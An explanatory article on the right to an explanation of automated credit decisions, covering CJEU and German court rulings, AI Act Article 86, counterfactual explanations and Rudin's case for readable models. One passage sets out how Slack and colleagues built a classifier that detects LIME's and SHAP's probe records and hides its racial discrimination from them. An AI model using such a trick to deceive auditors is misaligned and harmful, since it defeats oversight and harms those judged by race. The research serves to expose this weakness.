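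The phone operator had refused the contract, while Dun & Bradstreet had only calculated a score. The CJEU had already ruled on this kind of arrangement in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau Schufa. According to PwC Legal's summary of the rulings, scoring is itself an automated decision if the score is a decisive factor in what the lender does. A credit bureau therefore can't send the customer back to the operator for an explanation, since the operator may know only the score.

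Scholars long disputed whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) points out that the word "explanation" appears only in recital 71 of the preamble, and that some scholars read the binding articles as giving no more than a limited right to be informed. The CJEU decided that Article 15(1)(h) gives "a genuine right to an explanation".

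### Why a list of every step is not enough

An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought CK should get the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the formula assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the company would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

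The CJEU set a different standard. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula alone is not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from this duty.

The CJEU reasoned that people need to understand why a decision went against them in order to contest it. Dun & Bradstreet would therefore still have broken the law if it had sent CK every step of the calculation and she had checked them all, even though the calculation might then no longer have been opaque to her in Humphreys's sense. The law does not require that people be able to check each step, which is the ability Humphreys thought they had lost.

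Nothing in the judgment indicates that Dun & Bradstreet used machine learning. The obstacle was secrecy, the first of Burrell's sources of opacity. A short formula can be as inaccessible as a deep network if its owner refuses to disclose it.

### Trade secrets and later rulings

Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the customer gets to see.

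This arrangement also helps with a problem the Viennese judges had raised, which is that a customer who receives a short, clear explanation can't tell whether it is true. In CK's case there were signs that it was not, since the score she had received contradicted the refusal. The CJEU required the company to explain any difference between the result it had given her and the result of the "actual" profiling. An authority with the power to demand the formula can check the explanation against it, which CK can't do because she never sees the formula.

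National courts have since disagreed about the details. A court in Bayreuth ruled that the explanation must cover which data affect the score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrets do not block the claim (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). The higher regional court in Dresden likewise ordered Schufa to tell four people how it had weighted its criteria.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice set the Dresden judgments aside on 21 October 2026. According to Reuters' *Schufa erzielt am BGH Teilerfolg über Auskunftspflicht* (2026), the Dresden judges should first have established that the score had harmed the four people. But the federal court made such harm easier to prove. According to dpa-AFX's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), a customer need only show that Schufa passed on a score and that a refusal followed at about the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive. It also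 found the information Schufa gave the four in 2023 inadequate. Berliner Zeitung's *Schufa-Urteil* describes that information as tables of scores, ratings and probabilities of payment, with a reference to further information online.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court similarly rejected the view that the mere possibility of harm is enough (VwGH, 2026). PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR Austrian court rules* reports that the court also decided that the general economic statistics a bureau feeds into its algorithm are not in themselves personal data.

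On these readings, someone who wants to find a mistake before she is refused a flat or a loan has no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). A new German law, in force from 20 November 2026, closes this gap for credit scores by requiring Schufa to explain its calculations even if no one has been refused anything.

### The right in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. If an organisation relies on a high-risk AI system for a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.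 Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right also applies when a human makes the decision based on the system's output. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so a customer in CK's position would probably still rely on the GDPR.

The Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions, according to the amended text reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation is therefore formally in force, but it is doubtful whether anyone can use it before then.

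The European consumer organisation BEUC wants the CJEU's standard to apply to Article 86 too. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that what people need to see depends on their other rights. For example, someone with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, and someone with a right not to suffer discrimination needs to see which factors influenced the decision.

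### Several true answers to one question

The CJEU suggested that a company could explain a decision by telling the customer to what extent different data about her would have led to a different result. Philosophers and computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly because a company can give them without revealing how its model works.

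Suppose a credit bureau uses this invented formula and recommends a contract for anyone who scores at least 50:

score = 2 × income + 5 × years − 15 × missed + 15 × district

"Income" is monthly income in hundreds of euros, "years" is the number of years at the current address, and "missed" is the number of missed payments on record. "District" is 1 for people who live in a part of town where few people default, and 0 for everyone else. A customer earns €2,000 a month, has lived at the same address for two years, has missed one payment and lives outside that part of town. She scores 35, and the operator refuses her.

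| Change in her data | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 + 10 − 15 + 0 | 35 |
| Income of €2,750 | 55 + 10 − 15 + 0 | 50 |
| Five years at the address | 40 + 25 − 15 + 0 | 50 |
| No missed payment | 40 + 10 − 0 + 0 | 50 |
| Favoured district | 40 + 10 − 15 + 15 | 50 |
| Income of €2,500 and three years at the address | 50 + 15 − 15 + 0 | 50 |

Every row after the first describes a change that would have got her the contract. The bureau could truthfully tell her only that "you would have been accepted with an income of €2,750". But if the missed payment belongs to another person with the same name, that answer is useless to her, while the one about the missed payment would win her case. The answer about the district might lead her to ask whether the bureau is penalising people for where they live. A company that chooses which true answer to give can steer customers away from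 the ones that would embarrass it.

Wachter and colleagues' method looks for the smallest change. In simplified form, it searches for altered data x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the model, y′ is the result the customer wanted, d is the distance between her real data x and the altered data, and λ is a weight large enough to make the altered data actually produce that result. Euros and years have no common unit, so the method divides each change by how much that item typically varies among people. If incomes typically vary by €500 and time at an address by four years, the extra €750 counts as 1.5 and the extra three years as 0.75, so the method reports the address. If incomes vary by €1,500, the €750 counts as only 0.5, and the method reports the income. The same customer with the same formula would thus get a different explanation depending on who else is in the data.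 Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, which seems the least a company should do.

A true counterfactual can also be bad advice. If the customer moved to the favoured district, she would gain 15 points but lose the 10 for her two years at the old address. Her score would be 40, and the operator would refuse her again.

Despite these faults, a counterfactual is useful when the model is opaque, because anyone with access to the model can check it by changing the data and running the model once, however many steps that run involves. An authority could do this for CK without learning how the model works.

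### Explanations that hide the reason

Many explanation tools give a more general answer by listing the factors that mattered most. LIME, one of the best known, makes many small random changes to a person's data, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple formula to them. The factors with the largest weights in this formula are the explanation.

Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues showed how to deceive such tools in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). Using the records of 6,172 criminal defendants, they wrote a program that labelled people high-risk purely because of their race. To hide this, they trained a detector to recognise LIME's randomly altered records, which often look unlike those of any real person. The program used race when the detector judged a record to be real, and otherwise used a meaningless column they had added to the data. Before this change, LIME ranked race as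 the most important factor in every test case. Afterwards it never ranked race first and identified the meaningless column instead, although the program still judged real defendants by race. The method also worked on SHAP, another popular tool, but less well.

The researchers did the same with 1,000 German loan applications and a program that decided by gender. The experiment shows what a dishonest company could do, but it doesn't measure how often honest companies' explanations are wrong. The law has to deal with dishonest companies too, and a regulator who asked only for LIME's output would have passed a program that discriminated by race. A better test would be to compare decisions about real people who differ in race but are otherwise similar, because the detector would have no artificial records to recognise.

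An honest explanation can also misrepresent how a model reached its decision. If a simple formula used to explain an opaque model agrees with it for 90% of applicants, 1,000 of every 10,000 people who ask for an explanation will receive one that implies the opposite of the decision they got. For the other 9,000, the formula may still have reached the model's decision for a different reason.

### Rudin's alternative

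The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks this approach is a mistake. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation can be completely faithful to an opaque model only if it is equivalent to the model, which would make the opaque model unnecessary. For decisions about credit, bail or medical treatment, she wants people to use models they can follow directly.

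Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. She argues that the difference is often negligible for data in tables, where each column already means something. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), which she wrote with Joanna Radin, describes her best-known evidence, a 2018 competition run by the American credit-scoring company FICO. FICO supplied data on about 10,000 people who had applied for credit secured on their homes. Entrants had to use an opaque model to predict who would repay, and then explain that model. Rudin's team found that deep networks and much simpler methods differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, which was within the margin of error. The team entered a readable model despite the instructions. It sorts an applicant's data into ten groups, such as late payments, calculates a risk for each group,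 and combines the ten risks into a final score.

This is good evidence that an opaque model was unnecessary for those data. It is weaker evidence about credit scoring generally, because the data set was only one of modest size and FICO's experts had already reduced each applicant's history to 23 informative numbers. A lender with a million applicants might also care about a difference too small to detect among 10,000, since one percentage point of a million is 10,000 decisions. Still, the burden of proof seems to lie with the lender. Schufa has moved in Rudin's direction. Since March 2026 it has offered a score from 100 to 999 points based on 12 defined criteria, according to t3n's *BGH-Urteil zum Schufa-Score* (2026).

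Rudin's argument is much less convincing for images, sound and text. A single pixel of a mammogram means nothing by itself, and nobody has written a short table of points that classifies mammograms as well as a deep network does. Rudin and her colleagues have built image classifiers that support each label with similar parts of training pictures, such as the head of a bird of the same species. These classifiers are almost as accurate as ordinary networks, but they still use a deep network to determine which parts count as similar, so much of the opacity remains.

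Readable models can also mislead people. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Daniel Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 participants to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a model, and let some of them see how it worked (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2021). People who saw a simple model with few factors were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing the model's serious mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to look at. Trained credit officers might do better than these members of the public.

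A customer may also read too much into a simple formula. The invented formula gives five points for each year at an address, but that does not mean that staying put makes people pay their bills. The formula never mentions ethnicity, though the district may stand in for it. Because the formula is readable, anyone can see that it uses the district and ask why, much as researchers noticed the problem with the asthma rule by reading it.

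### Is there a moral right to an explanation?

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people are owed explanations whatever the law currently requires. Her argument rests on what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and pursue them within an institution's rules. A person who knows what lenders reward can decide whether to pay off a debt before she applies for a loan. If a lender refuses her, she has to know why in order to point out a mistake or hold someone responsible. People can't simply opt out of the banks, employers and public offices that have power over them, and Vredenburgh concludes that their interest in self-advocacy is strong enough to give those institutions a duty to explain.

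Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg disagree, arguing in *No Right to an Explanation* that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. One reason to doubt the right is that an explanation may not be the best way to protect the interests Vredenburgh has in mind. Most people who receive one will do nothing with it. They might be better off with accurate records, regular audits for discrimination, and a quick appeal to someone who looks at the case afresh. That person doesn't need to know what the machine did, just as a second doctor can examine a patient without knowing how the first reached a diagnosis. Loan officers, too, often give reasons they made up afterwards, and few people think this violates a basic right.

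This is a serious objection to a right to explanations of *how* a model works, but it weakens Vredenburgh's argument less than it seems to. A customer who appeals has to decide what evidence to bring. If the refusal was due to a missed payment, she should bring the receipt, and if it was due to her income, a payslip. Without any explanation, she has to guess or bring everything. Audits catch patterns across thousands of people but may well miss a single debt filed under the wrong name, which the customer would spot at once. A list of the data that counted against her, with an honest account of which were decisive, would usually be enough, even if nobody could explain how training had arrived at the weights.

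### Whether a good record is enough

A lender might argue, following Durán, that careful testing of its model justifies people in believing the output without an explanation. Suppose that 80% of the people it refuses would have failed to pay. Out of 1,000 refused customers, 200 would have paid. The 80% figure may well justify the lender's policy, but it is the same for all 1,000, so the 200 can't use it to show that they differ from the rest. It also doesn't answer a customer who objects to the rule itself. Accurate predictions would not excuse a lender that refused people because of their religion.

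Records of how often a model is right can nevertheless support a challenge that no individual explanation would reveal. Suppose 90% of the refusals given to men were right, but only 60% of those given to women. Each refused woman might receive a truthful account of her missed payment and her income, and never learn that refusals of women were wrong four times as often as refusals of men. To contest a decision properly, people need the reasons in their own case and someone with access to everyone else's cases. An accuracy figure would have been of particularly little use to CK, because the score Dun & Bradstreet showed her was apparently not the one that led to the refusal.
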